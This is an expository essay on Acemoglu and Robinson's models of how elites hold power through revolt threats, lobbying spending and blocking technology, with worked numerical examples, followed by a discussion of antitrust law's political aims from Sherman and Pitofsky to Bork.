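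## How groups hold power through threats and spending

Acemoglu and Robinson have modelled two sources of de facto power. One is the threat of revolt, which they use to explain how poor people won the vote. The other is money that each member of the elite decides privately to spend, which they use to explain why elites often survive democratic reform.

### Why an elite would give away the vote

Giving poor people the vote usually costs rich people money. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867, when many working men in the towns first got the vote, to nearly 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War probably accounts for part of the rise. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite extended the vote because it feared a revolution and because the poor would not have believed a cheaper promise.

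Each year in their model has three steps:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are able to revolt this year. In most years they may not be.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it doesn't, it sets the tax rate itself, and the government shares the revenue equally among everyone.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate from then on.

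In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson list wars, harvest failures and depressions as times when the poor have a chance to challenge those in power. They also count strikes, demonstrations and riots as threats, with revolution as the extreme case.

In the model, a revolt always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but it permanently destroys part of the economy. The poor therefore compare all of a smaller output with their present share of a larger one. In the simplest version of the condition, given in Acemoglu's lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), the poor gain from revolt if the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output that the revolt would destroy.

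Suppose a country produces 1,000 a year, of which the elite receives 600 and the poor 400. If a revolt would destroy 45 percent of output, the poor would have 550 to share, so they would gain by revolting. If it would destroy 65 percent, they would have only 350, and the elite could safely ignore them.

With a loss of 45 percent, the elite has to offer the poor something. Suppose taxes can move at most 200 a year from the elite to the poor, because the rich would hide income from a higher tax. A transfer of 200 gives the poor 600 this year, more than the 550 they would get from a revolt. But the gains from a revolt last, while the elite will pay only as long as it feels threatened. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the poor if they value each year's income at 0.9 times the same income a year earlier.

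| Outcome | Worth to the poor |
| --- | --- |
| Revolt | 5,500 |
| Transfers only when threatened, with a threat one year in ten | 4,380 |
| Transfers only when threatened, with a threat every other year | 5,100 |
| Transfers only when threatened, with a threat nine years in ten | 5,820 |
| The vote, with a transfer every year | 6,000 |

If the threat of revolt comes one year in ten, transfers can't prevent a revolt, but extending the vote can. The elite then keeps 400 a year instead of losing everything.

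A binding promise would suit the elite better than granting the vote. If the elite could commit to paying the poor 150 a year forever, the poor would do as well as from a revolt, and the elite would keep 450 a year, worth 4,500. But once the threat has passed, the elite would do better to stop paying and concede the vote at the next threat, which is worth about 5,050. The poor can foresee this, so they don't accept the promise. The vote solves this commitment problem because the poor keep the power to set the tax even when there is no threat.

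The table also explains a result that Acemoglu and Robinson call perhaps paradoxical. Well-organised poor people, who can threaten the elite in most years, are less likely to get the vote, because the elite will have to keep paying them anyway. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe and a strong labour movement, and Bismarck gave workers a welfare state. Britain and France, where socialists were weaker, extended the franchise. The contrast is not so sharp, since all German men over 25 could vote after 1870, although landlords controlled rural voting and the parliament couldn't appoint ministers.

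The outcome is less predictable when threats are neither rare nor constant. If the threat comes every other year, transfers alone aren't enough. But the poor may accept them for now if they expect to get the vote next time, which tempts the elite to hold out. In the version Acemoglu taught in 2026, the elite sometimes extends the vote and sometimes gambles by holding out, and some of these gambles end in revolution. The 2000 article, which Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected, has no such middle case.

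Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes little about how poor people come to organise. They assume that rebels can exclude anyone who stays at home from the gains, so nobody has a reason to free-ride. They also set aside the possibility that everyone stays at home because everyone expects the others to. The difficulty of organising affects the model only through the probability that a threat occurs.

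### Did fear of revolt win the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson count the Luddite and Swing riots among the unrest that led to the Reform Act of 1832. Earl Grey, the prime minister, said his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". An economic slump and riots in Hyde Park came before the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's Conservatives gave way on voting reform in November 1918, when workers were protesting and revolutions had broken out in Russia and Germany.

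The 1832 Act fits the model badly, however. It left about 23 million people without a vote, including nearly all of the poor, and in the model a reform that leaves the poor in a minority does not work as a commitment. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to explain gradual reform. France poses a different problem. It adopted universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. The vote is a better guarantee than a promise only if it is harder to take back, and Acemoglu's slides list why elites don't take it back as an open question.

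Other scholars think reformers had motives besides fear. Enlightenment ideas may have persuaded them that excluding most people was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values explain why British women got the vote, but doubt that they explain why poor men did, because the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread through Europe long before Sweden and Germany democratized. Another explanation is that politicians hoped the new voters would support them out of gratitude. Benjamin Disraeli, whose Conservatives passed the 1867 Act, is the usual example. But the Act raised the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties, where his party was strong, and he lost the next election.

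Acemoglu also describes theories in which the elite gains from extending the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) suggest that a wider vote can reduce costly political favours, and Galor and Moav (2008) suggest that employers wanted educated workers.

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels challenge Acemoglu and Robinson's theory more directly in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). They argue that newly rich people push for democracy because they fear a state that could seize their property more than they fear poor voters. This fits the 1832 Act, which mostly helped the middle class, better than Acemoglu and Robinson's theory does. It fits 1867 less well. Lord Elcho, who opposed reform, thought democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich", and Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign that the British middle class wanted workers to vote. It also doesn't explain why the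 Swedish elite gave way only when workers took to the streets. The two theories may explain different reforms.

Aidt and Jensen (2012) tested the threat theory statistically for Europe. They related the share of adults who could vote to measures of revolutionary threat, comparing each country with itself over time. Because a government that is about to reform may itself provoke unrest, they used political changes in other countries, weighted by distance, as an outside source of variation in the threat. This helps, but it is hard to tell with this method whether news from abroad frightened elites or persuaded them that reform was right. Acemoglu concludes that some evidence is consistent with the theory but that much remains to be done.

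The theory explains the effect of inequality less well. In Acemoglu's slides, the elite can also repress a revolt, which always works but costs it part of its income in each year of threat. In an equal country, poor people have no reason to revolt. In a very unequal one, democracy would cost the elite so much that it prefers repression. The theory therefore predicts that democracy emerges at middling levels of inequality.

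In the numerical example, where a threat arises one year in ten, the elite would choose repression unless each use of it cost at least about 1.75 times the elite's annual income. The elite would therefore plausibly extend the vote only if repression does lasting harm or is likely to fail, as it was in Germany in 1918, when army units were in revolt.

Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) found conflict over distribution in just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, and a substantial number took place in very unequal countries. This suggests the threat theory covers many cases but is not a general account of democratization.

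The evidence on how democracy affects inequality is also mixed. In Britain, the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, soon after the voting reforms of 1867 and 1884. But governments introduced pensions, health insurance and minimum wages only between 1906 and 1914, after that fall. Free schooling came earlier and may have helped. Across countries, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, found that democracies collect more tax but have a much smaller effect on inequality, or none.

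Acemoglu lists several possible reasons why democracy may not reduce inequality. The end of apartheid, for example, opened skilled jobs to Black South Africans, which could increase inequality among them. Middle-class voters may direct public money to themselves, and politicians may hand out benefits in exchange for support. The old elite may also keep its influence by other means, which the threat model leaves out.

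### Why a few rich people outspend many poor ones

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a yearly contest for power between landowners and workers. The winner decides whether labour law holds wages down and whether the country will be a democracy next year. The landowners' power depends on how much they spend on lobbying, bribery or armed force. The workers' power comes from their numbers, which help them more in some years than in others, and they have a further advantage in a democracy. Workers can spend money too, but in equilibrium they don't.

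Suppose a law that holds down wages would move $5 million a year from 10,000 workers to ten landowners. Each landowner would gain $500,000, and each worker would lose $500. The workers are sure to block the law if nobody spends anything, but each $100,000 the landowners spend halves the workers' chance. These figures are invented and cover only the first year.

The first $100,000 cuts the workers' chance of winning from 100% to 50%. That is worth $250,000 to the landowner who pays, so one of them pays it. The next $100,000 cuts the chance to 25%, which is worth $125,000 to whoever pays. A third $100,000 would be worth only $62,500, so nobody pays it. The landowners spend $200,000 in all, and the workers win one year in four.

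If all 10,000 workers paid $10 each, they could cancel half of that spending. Their chance of winning would double to one in two, which is worth $125 to each of them. But a worker who pays $10 alone raises her own expected income by about a cent, so she free-rides.

The landowners free-ride too. When one pays, the other nine gain as much as he does. If they acted together, they would spend $500,000. The model only requires each member of the elite to have enough at stake that some spending pays for itself, so they need not be united or conspire. With five landowners instead of ten, each would gain $1 million from the law, and total spending would rise to $300,000. This matches the finding that American companies lobby more after they merge.

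In general, a member of the elite spends up to the point where

φ · f · (ΔR + β · ΔV) = 1

Here φ is the power that a dollar buys, and f is how much a small increase in power raises the elite's chance of winning. ΔR is the member's gain this year from a favourable law. β · ΔV is the value of starting next year outside a democracy, discounted because it comes later. The left side is the return on the last dollar spent, and the right side is that dollar.

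### When spending cancels a reform

Suppose the country becomes a democracy, which gives the workers a new advantage worth $100,000 of spending. The landowners offset it by spending $300,000 instead of $200,000, and the workers still win one year in four. Democracy has changed neither the price of influence nor the value of winning, so the landowners keep spending until their odds are the same as before.

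Acemoglu and Robinson call this "invariance". The workers are no better off under the new system, and the landowners are worse off because they spend more. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that such waste may be one reason many democracies have disappointing economies.

The elite's spending fully cancels the effect of the vote only under strict conditions. Influence must cost the same per unit however much the elite buys, the vote must add a fixed amount to the workers' power, and money must work as well in a democracy as it did before. If the reform also doubled the cost of influence, for instance by stopping local violence or the capture of parties, the landowners would stop spending once the workers' chance of winning had fallen to one in two, which is twice what it was before the reform.

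A large enough advantage can also keep the landowners out of politics. Suppose the vote is worth $300,000 of spending. A landowner acting alone would have to spend $400,000 for an even chance of winning, and that chance is worth only $250,000 to him, so he spends nothing. But if the others are spending enough, he will spend too. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that whether a democracy becomes secure may depend partly on what people expect.

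Reforms between these extremes can backfire. In the full model, landowners also spend to avoid starting the next year in a democracy. A moderately larger advantage for the workers makes starting in a democracy worse for the landowners, so they spend enough to win more often than before. However, Acemoglu and Robinson say this result becomes ambiguous if money works less well in a democracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a country where it is harder to abolish democracy than to get a favourable law. Elections can then continue for a long time while the landowners get the labour law they want, even more often than they would without elections. Landowners have an extra reason to spend in a democracy because they hope to end it, and this spending also wins them laws. Acemoglu and Robinson call this "captured democracy" and note that the result depends on their choice of mathematical functions.

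Their main example is the American South. Former slaves gained the vote after the Civil War, but landowners kept wages low and workers uneducated for almost another hundred years through violence, intimidation and laws that made it hard to change jobs. By contrast, they argue, England's revolution of 1688 weakened both the elite's votes and its money, because it gave Parliament more power and also removed royal privileges and monopolies.

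The South shows that an elite can defeat a reform, but it is weaker evidence for the model's mechanism. Southern landowners outspent Black voters, but they also reversed the reform by taking away Black people's votes, and part of their power came from terror. Acemoglu and Robinson don't estimate how much power a dollar buys or how often elites fully offset reforms. Casey Mulligan and Kevin Tsui propose another reason that democracies and dictatorships often have similar policies, which is that the two differ little in formal power. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the same elite survives, but in parts of Africa after independence, a new elite adopted the worst practices of the old one.

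Of their models, this one comes closest to showing how private choices shift political power, because each landowner decides independently. But the landowners all buy influence on purpose, whereas a company that replaces its staff to save money affects the contest for power only indirectly, by changing what the two sides can do or what they stand to win.

### If owners need workers less or influence gets cheaper

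Acemoglu and Robinson don't analyse replaced workers in either model, so the following steps are inference.

In the threat model, workers have leverage because they can hurt the elite by refusing to cooperate. In the earlier country, the elite earns 600 a year. A three-month strike that stopped all production would cost the elite 150, so the elite would pay up to 150 to avoid it. If half of production could continue without the strikers, the elite would pay at most 75. Conceding the vote would cost the elite 200 a year for ever, which is worth 2,000 today, so no strike of this size would win it. As workers become easier to replace, they therefore first lose the ability to win ordinary concessions, such as higher pay or a better labour law.

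The effect on revolt is harder to predict. If replacing workers raises the elite's share of income from 60 to 80 percent, a revolt that destroys 45 percent of output would raise the income of the poor from 200 to 550, a much larger gain than before. The poor would have more reason to revolt but fewer shared workplaces in which to organise, so threats would probably be rarer. In a country without democracy, rarer threats make promises of transfers less credible, and the elite has to choose between repression and extending the vote. It will choose repression more often if the police and the army also need fewer people.

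In the simple threat model, poor people never lose the vote once they have it. In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson allow the elite to take it back in a coup, and they expect greater inequality to make democracies less stable. A country could therefore keep its elections while the pressure that first produced them weakens, and the change would not be visible until an elite tried to end the elections.

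The spending model also implies that workers benefit politically when owners need few of them, because those owners gain less by holding down wages. If each landowner's gain from the law fell from $500,000 to $250,000, the landowners would spend only $100,000, and the workers would win every other year instead of one year in four. This applies only to laws about wages. Owners would have more at stake in the taxation of profits and would presumably spend more on that.

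Cheaper influence helps the landowners. Suppose $50,000 now buys as much influence as $100,000 did, and the other figures stay the same as in the first example. The landowners buy three rounds of influence instead of two, and the workers' chance of winning falls from one in four to one in eight. Yet the landowners' total spending falls from $200,000 to $150,000. Acemoglu and Robinson show that, when money works equally well with and without democracy, cheaper influence always raises the elite's chance of winning but can either raise or lower its spending. An observer who tracked only spending could conclude that the landowners were losing interest in politics just as they became more powerful. This supports Zingales's view that outcomes are a better guide to corporate power than spending.

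In the spending model, the effect of workers losing leverage depends on whether owners are already spending. If they are, and workers lose leverage worth $100,000 of spending, the owners will spend $100,000 less and win as often as before, so the law doesn't change. But suppose the workers' advantage was worth $300,000, enough to keep the owners out of politics, and it falls to $100,000. A single owner can now spend $200,000 for an even chance of winning, which is worth $250,000 to him. Once he has paid, another owner gains by spending a further $100,000, and the workers' chance of winning falls from certainty to one in four.

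## Why those who lose power cannot buy it back

Suppose a group of owners has enough influence to pass a labour law that brings them $5 million a year and costs their workers $8 million. Both sides would do better if the workers paid the owners $6 million a year to drop the law. If people could always make such deals in politics, no law that did more harm than good would survive, whoever held power. Economists call this idea the political Coase theorem. The workers would still care a great deal who held power, because the deal would leave them $6 million a year poorer than if the owners had no such influence.

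*Why not a political Coase theorem* (Acemoglu, 2003) compares the theorem with two other views of how countries choose policies. If the theorem is roughly right, a policy that looks wasteful to an outsider probably suits local conditions the outsider has missed. In the second view, leaders want good policies but disagree about which ones are good, and some are wrong. Acemoglu favours the third view, social conflict, in which the people who hold power choose policies that serve themselves at everyone else's expense.

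Mistaken beliefs do not explain well why bad policies last. In 1950 an intelligent person could have believed that central planning would make North Korea richer than the South. By the 1980s the South was far richer, and the North's leaders still did not abandon it. They may still have believed in planning, but reform would also have put their positions at risk.

Selfish owners would still rather have $6 million than $5 million, so selfishness alone does not refute the theorem either. Acemoglu's argument against it is that those in power cannot commit to a deal. The fishery can sue a mill that takes its money and pollutes anyway, but no outside authority can enforce a promise by the people who control the law. If the workers pay first, the owners can keep the money and still pass the law. If the workers offer to pay afterwards, the owners have to give something up first and trust the workers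 to pay.

Owners and workers who deal with each other every year may still be able to keep a bargain. Suppose the workers pay $6 million at the start of each year and stop for good if the owners ever pass the law. If the owners value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, keeping the bargain is worth $60 million to them. Passing the law brings them $11 million this year and $5 million a year afterwards, which is worth $56 million, so they keep the bargain. But if they have a one in ten chance of losing power each year, keeping the bargain is worth $31.6 million and passing the law is worth $32.3 million. The workers could save the bargain by paying $6.5 million a year. Once the chance of losing power passes about 31 percent a year, even the full $8 million is not enough.

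This kind of bargain works because the workers can stop paying. It is harder to use when power itself is for sale. Suppose the owners agree to restore a union's legal protections in return for payments over ten years. Once the union is strong again, it no longer needs anything from the owners and can stop paying. If it pays everything in advance, the owners may keep both the money and their power.

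A laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the argument about commitment. Participants reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when one side had more ways to commit than the other, and even when using them required the players to redistribute power. But the experimenters could supply enforcement from outside the game, which real politics lacks.

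Efficient bargains also seem to be rare in policy. Coase's 1960 article is one of the most cited in economics, yet no American environmental law relies mainly on his approach, according to an extract in Cambridge University Press' *Where's Coase* (2026). Only a few countries use property rights to prevent overfishing. Gary Libecap, an economist at the University of California, gives a reason other than commitment in *Where's Coase* (2026). He argues that public officials have different motives from private parties, who keep the gains from an efficient deal. An official who arranges a good fishing agreement, for example, doesn't receive any of the gains. Ordinary bargaining costs may also matter, so the rarity of Coasean laws doesn't show how much of the problem comes from broken promises.

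### Rulers who refuse useful technology

The commitment problem also affects people who hold power and expect to lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, distinguish economic losers, whose income a new technology reduces, from political losers, whose power it reduces. Economic losers without power, such as the Luddites, cannot stop the technology. People who are sure to keep their power can allow the technology and tax the gains. Those who have power now but fear losing it have both the means and the motive to block the technology.

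In their model, a monopolist controls the government and a rival has a better technology. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 from its old product if it blocks the rival, or collects 14 in taxes from the rival if it admits it. Blocking costs 2, and the monopolist receives another 30 in taxes if it stays in power. If its power is safe either way, it gets 44 by admitting the rival and 38 by blocking, so it admits the rival. Now suppose it has a 90 percent chance of keeping power if it blocks and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. Blocking is then worth 35 on average (10 + 0.9 × 30 − 2) and admitting the rival 22 (0.5 × 44), so it blocks. The rival might promise to make up the difference, but the monopolist could not collect if it had lost power.

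The elite in Acemoglu's Nobel lecture, which refused a technology that would have enriched it, is in the same position. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) adds political competition to this argument. A ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, and citizens then decide whether to replace him. Any challenger who takes over adopts the technology.

Three numbers determine the ruler's choice:

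- μ is his advantage over a challenger. At zero the two are evenly matched, and higher values mean weaker competition.
- α is the gain from the technology. If α is 1.1, output rises by 10 percent, and so does the ruler's tax income.
- γ is how much the technology erodes his advantage. If γ is 2, his advantage is twice as large when he refuses the technology as when he adopts it.

He keeps power with probability ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he refuses, with both probabilities limited to between 0 and 1. The α − 1 is subtracted because citizens resent losing the extra output. He refuses when the second probability is more than α times the first. The table uses α = 1.1 and γ = 2.

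| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he refuses | Value of adopting (chance × 1.1) | Value of refusing | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 0.66 | 0.60 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 | Refuses |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

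A ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because citizens would probably throw him out if he refused, and a completely secure ruler adopts it because he has nothing to fear. With these numbers, a ruler refuses when his advantage is between about 0.17 and 0.41, because his hold on power is then strong enough to be worth protecting but the technology could break it.

The result depends on the assumption that new technology erodes the ruler's advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that without this assumption, no ruler would ever refuse new technology. They give several reasons it might be true. New technology may enrich rivals, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also make the ruler's knowledge of his enemies obsolete. A king who knows that two of his ten provinces are rebellious can send half his army to each. If railways and factories change which provinces are dangerous,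 and he no longer knows which ones are, he has to send a tenth of it to each province.

They also find that rulers are more likely to refuse when they earn high rents from office, such as income from feudal land, and less likely to refuse when the workforce is educated, because education raises the gains from industry. A foreign threat can change the decision too. Suppose a ruler with an advantage of 0.2 has a 60 percent chance of escaping invasion if he refuses the technology and a 66 percent chance if he adopts it. Adopting is now worth 0.51 and refusing 0.48, so he adopts.

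### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson test their argument informally against nineteenth-century Europe. The industry figures are manufacturing output per person, with the United Kingdom in 1900 set at 100.

| Country | Railway track in 1850 (km) | Industry per person, 1800 | Industry per person, 1913 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 14,518 | 9 | 126 |
| Britain | 9,797 | 16 | 115 |
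| Germany | 5,856 | 8 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 1,357 | 7 | 32 |
| Russia | 501 | 6 | 20 |

Landowners held power across Europe, and industry threatened their incomes by drawing workers to the towns and, later, by bringing cheap imported food. They reacted very differently from country to country. The Austrian emperor Francis I refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Austria built none until after he died in 1835. Under Tsar Nikolai I (1825–1855), Russia built one railway line. Its government feared that factories would gather revolutionaries in the cities and that railways would let them travel.

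The British aristocracy did little to help industry but did not resist it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this was because its position was secure. The House of Lords protected landed interests until after 1906, and the aristocracy gave up power slowly. In Germany the Junkers, the landed nobility of the Prussian east, formed the "Iron and Rye" coalition with industrialists and from the 1870s obtained tariffs on imported food. Both groups lost economically but received something in return because they kept enough power to insist on it. The Russian and Austrian elites did not expect to have that power after a revolution.

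The remarks by officials and historians are good evidence for the central claim, that these rulers feared losing power. The evidence on middling competition is much weaker. Nobody measured how secure each elite was, and it is easy to call an elite secure after learning that it accepted railways. The 2000 article describes Britain and Germany as having more open and legitimate political systems than Russia, while the 2006 article stresses how entrenched the British and German aristocracies were. These descriptions are compatible, but the model could also have been made to fit a less successful Britain.

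The timing of Germany's railways also fits poorly with an explanation based on elite security. According to the 2006 article, Prussian officials were suspicious of railways until attitudes changed in the 1850s. Yet Germany already had more than four times as much track as the Habsburg Empire in 1850. Germany was then a collection of states, and Prussia could not block railways in the others, so competition between governments may have mattered as much as the security of any one elite.

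Defeat in the Crimean War changed Russian policy, and the arrival of the American fleet in 1853 helped change Japan's. Both cases fit the prediction about foreign threats. But Acemoglu and Robinson also say the Crimean defeat probably weakened the Tsar at home, which in their model can be a separate reason for a ruler to adopt technology. Tucker (2013), in *Leave it to losers*, complains that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once", explaining some outcomes by concessions to political losers and others by revolution. He prefers explanations such as Charles Tilly's, in which rulers' preparations for war shaped the kind of state they built. Russia after Crimea fits Tilly's account equally well. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation "necessarily speculative" and ask for proper statistical tests.

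### When power weakens the tax

A tax might work where bargaining fails, because it does not depend on the losers trusting anyone. In the earlier example of a thousand employers, a tax of 0.4 per unit reduced their average choice, x1, from 1 to 0.8 and raised total welfare from −0.25 to −0.20. That example assumed the employers could not influence the authority that set the tax. Acemoglu and Robinson's model linking today's policy to tomorrow's power includes no such tax, so what follows extends their model.

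Suppose the government collects the tax in the second period, on what employers did in the first. By then power has shifted, and the tax is weaker:

t = 0.4(1 − c·p2)

As before, p2 = 0.5·x1 is the power that today's choices create, and c measures how strongly that power weakens the tax. Each employer is too small to affect the tax rate t, so it keeps adding units until one more would earn it less than the tax. This gives x1 = 1 − t/2.

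With c = 1, these equations give x1 of about 0.89 and a tax of 0.22. The employers have cut the tax almost in half, but total welfare is about −0.21, so most of the gain remains. With c = 2, the tax falls to zero, x1 returns to 1 and there is no gain.

| How strongly power weakens the tax (c) | Tax that remains | x1 | Total welfare | Share of the gain that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
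| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.200 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.84 | −0.202 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.89 | −0.210 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.94 | −0.225 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.250 | 0% |

At c = 2, the tax needed to hold employers at any x1 below 1 is five times what the weakened authority can charge. Employers therefore raise x1, which gives them more power and lowers the tax further, until the tax reaches zero. If c were 3 and the rate could go below zero, employers would turn the tax into a subsidy. Welfare would then fall to about −0.35, which is worse than with no tax.

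The outcome is worse with one large firm than with a thousand small ones. Suppose c = 1 and the firm cares only about its profit today and its tax bill. It chooses x1 = 1 because it knows that each extra unit lowers the tax rate on all its other units. It still pays a tax of 0.2 per unit, but the tax no longer changes what it does. The same political weakness eliminates a fifth of the gain with many small firms and all of it with one dominant firm.

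So capture can leave a tax almost intact or make it useless. We can't tell which from theory alone, and nobody has measured c. The example assumes that power weakens the tax linearly and that employers foresee this correctly.

If the government collected the tax immediately, before power had shifted, the full rate of 0.4 would apply and the whole gain would survive. This would work for a single round of decisions, but if employers make such choices every year, the power they gained last year already weakens this year's tax.

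### What can bind the powerful

Governments do partly bind themselves, by giving decisions to independent agencies and by writing constitutions. Even partial protection can help a lot. In the tax example, an independent agency that halves the effect of political pressure on the tax, reducing c from 2 to 1, preserves 80 percent of a gain that would otherwise disappear. But legislators usually control an agency's budget and appointments, so its independence lasts only as long as they have strong enough reasons not to interfere.

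A constitution has the same difficulty, because people have to enforce it. In *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, Bandeira (2024) asks when a powerful leader will obey limits that other self-interested people must enforce. The paper's opening example is Sudan, where a brief transition to democracy failed and civil war followed. A general deciding whether to oppose a leader who breaks the rules will consider what he personally stands to gain or lose. The vote has an advantage because millions of people have a reason to object when someone tries to take it away.

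In Britain and Germany, parliamentary institutions reassured the landed elites that they could defend themselves later, which made them more willing to accept industry. A credible guarantee to people who might lose power can therefore help everyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson, writing for the World Bank, note that some countries reform their politics and become more prosperous, but they call economists' understanding of how this happens "highly preliminary".

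A guarantee can also protect the wrong thing. The Mercatus Center's *Institutional Transition and the Problem of Credible Commitment* argues that what a government commits to matters even more than whether it can commit. The House of Lords gave British landowners a very credible guarantee, but it also let them obstruct laws that elected governments wanted, until Parliament limited the Lords' veto in 1911.

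## Attempts to regulate political effects through competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, lets governments stop mergers, break up monopolies and punish price-fixing. Lawyers have argued about the political effects of private deals longer in this field than in any other. *The Political Content of Antitrust* (Pitofsky, 1979) quotes Senator John Sherman, namesake of the first American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890. During the debate on the act, Sherman told his colleagues to heed the voters' appeal "or be ready for the socialist, the communist, and the nihilist."

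### Four American laws

Zingales credits four later laws with beginning to control corporate power in the United States. Before those laws, legal campaign spending had reached its highest level ever relative to the size of the economy. The railway owner Collis Huntington thought that if a politician refused to do the right thing without a bribe, it was "a man's duty to go up and bribe."

The Tillman Act of 1907 banned corporations from giving money directly to candidates for federal office. The Clayton Act of 1914 banned companies from buying a competitor's shares where this could substantially lessen competition, and banned people from sitting on the boards of two large competitors at once. It also declared that unions were not illegal conspiracies, which protected a source of political power that rivaled corporations, but the Supreme Court soon narrowed that protection.

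The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 made banks choose between taking deposits and selling new securities for companies, so one firm could no longer control both savers' money and other companies' access to investors.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 restricted pyramids, in which one company controls another that controls a third. If a family owns 51 percent of a company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of an electricity supplier, the family controls the supplier with about 13 percent of the supplier's capital. Two more layers would cut that to about 3.5 percent. The Act allowed at most two layers of holding companies above a supplier and generally confined each group to one connected system, so that a few families could no longer control suppliers across the country.

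| Law | What an official has to check | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tillman Act | Whether a company paid a candidate | Companies now donate through PACs, and since 2010 they may also spend freely on their own election advertising |
| Clayton Act | Whether a purchase may lessen competition | Companies bought rivals' factories instead of their shares until Congress closed the gap in 1950 |
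| Glass-Steagall Act | Whether one group does both kinds of banking | Congress dropped the ban on common ownership in 1999, after the Citigroup merger |
| Holding Company Act | How many layers a group has and where it operates | Congress repealed the Act in 2005 |

Three of these laws banned something an official could observe, and the Clayton Act's test was the effect on competition, so none of them required anyone to estimate how much political influence a company had.

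Zingales's evidence that the laws worked is mostly the order of events. Corporate influence was high, Congress passed the laws, Thurman Arnold enforced antitrust aggressively under Franklin Roosevelt, and the economy was less concentrated after 1950. But the Depression had also discredited business leaders, and unions had grown enormously. Nobody has separated the effect of the laws from these other changes, so the laws are better evidence that governments can administer such limits than of how much corporate influence the limits removed.

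### The case for counting political harm

Pitofsky was a law professor at Georgetown University who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. By 1979 economists and lawyers had largely persuaded the courts to consider only economic effects. He thought this was bad history and bad policy, for three reasons:

- Concentrated economic power can breed antidemocratic politics. Congress had this fear in mind when it strengthened the merger law in 1950.
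- Decisions that affect everyone, such as which technologies to use, should not depend on the private judgement of a few people.
- If a few giants came to dominate the economy, the state would eventually have to control them directly, so antitrust protects business from heavier regulation.

Pitofsky imagined one wealthy family buying the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. These papers hardly compete, because few people in Boston would choose a Houston paper over their own. A court that looked only at prices might find nothing wrong, even though one family would have a great deal of influence over the news. Pitofsky would have preferred a special law against such a purchase, but if the bill got stuck in committee, he wanted the Sherman Act to be flexible enough to stop it.

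Some critics replied that breaking up large firms does not reduce business's political influence, because small firms can lobby together. Pitofsky admitted there were almost no data on this, but he compared joint lobbying to cartels, which are hard to organise and keep together when they have many members. The later finding that lobbying rises after mergers gives his answer some support, though trade associations also lobby more when their members merge.

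He accepted that economic concerns should come first and that political ones should never decide a case alone. He rejected using antitrust to protect small firms from competition or to redistribute income, and he thought that few cases in 1979 needed a political explanation. He did not expect judges to measure political harm in every case, but proposed that political concerns could shape the rules themselves, which would "tilt" against concentration even if that meant some loss of efficiency. In 1927, for example, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether a price-fixing cartel had charged reasonable prices, because officials would then have had to supervise prices constantly.

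More recently, Ariel Katz has argued in *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law* that the purely economic view was a radical change, even at the University of Chicago, where it became dominant. Some founders of the Chicago School cared about antitrust's political side, but their successors dropped it without explaining why. Katz concludes that bringing it back would be legitimate and feasible, and perhaps desirable.

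### The case for consumer welfare alone

Robert Bork, the best-known of those successors, argued in 1978 that consumer welfare was the only proper goal of antitrust. He reasoned that a judge with several goals can justify almost any decision by choosing among them, and that choosing between values is a job for legislators. The Supreme Court adopted his phrase "consumer welfare" the following year.

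Bork's definition of consumer welfare included producers' profits. Suppose a merger cuts the cost of a product from $8 to $7 but lets the firm raise its price from $10 to $11, and sales fall from 100 units to 95. Consumers lose about $97, while profit rises from $200 to $380. On Bork's definition, welfare rises by about $83 even though consumers are worse off.

Herbert Hovenkamp (2023), who defends a consumer welfare test, blames Bork for much of the public's low opinion of it. He says people who apply such a test rarely measure welfare. They estimate changes in output or price, which both sides in a lawsuit can dispute with data.

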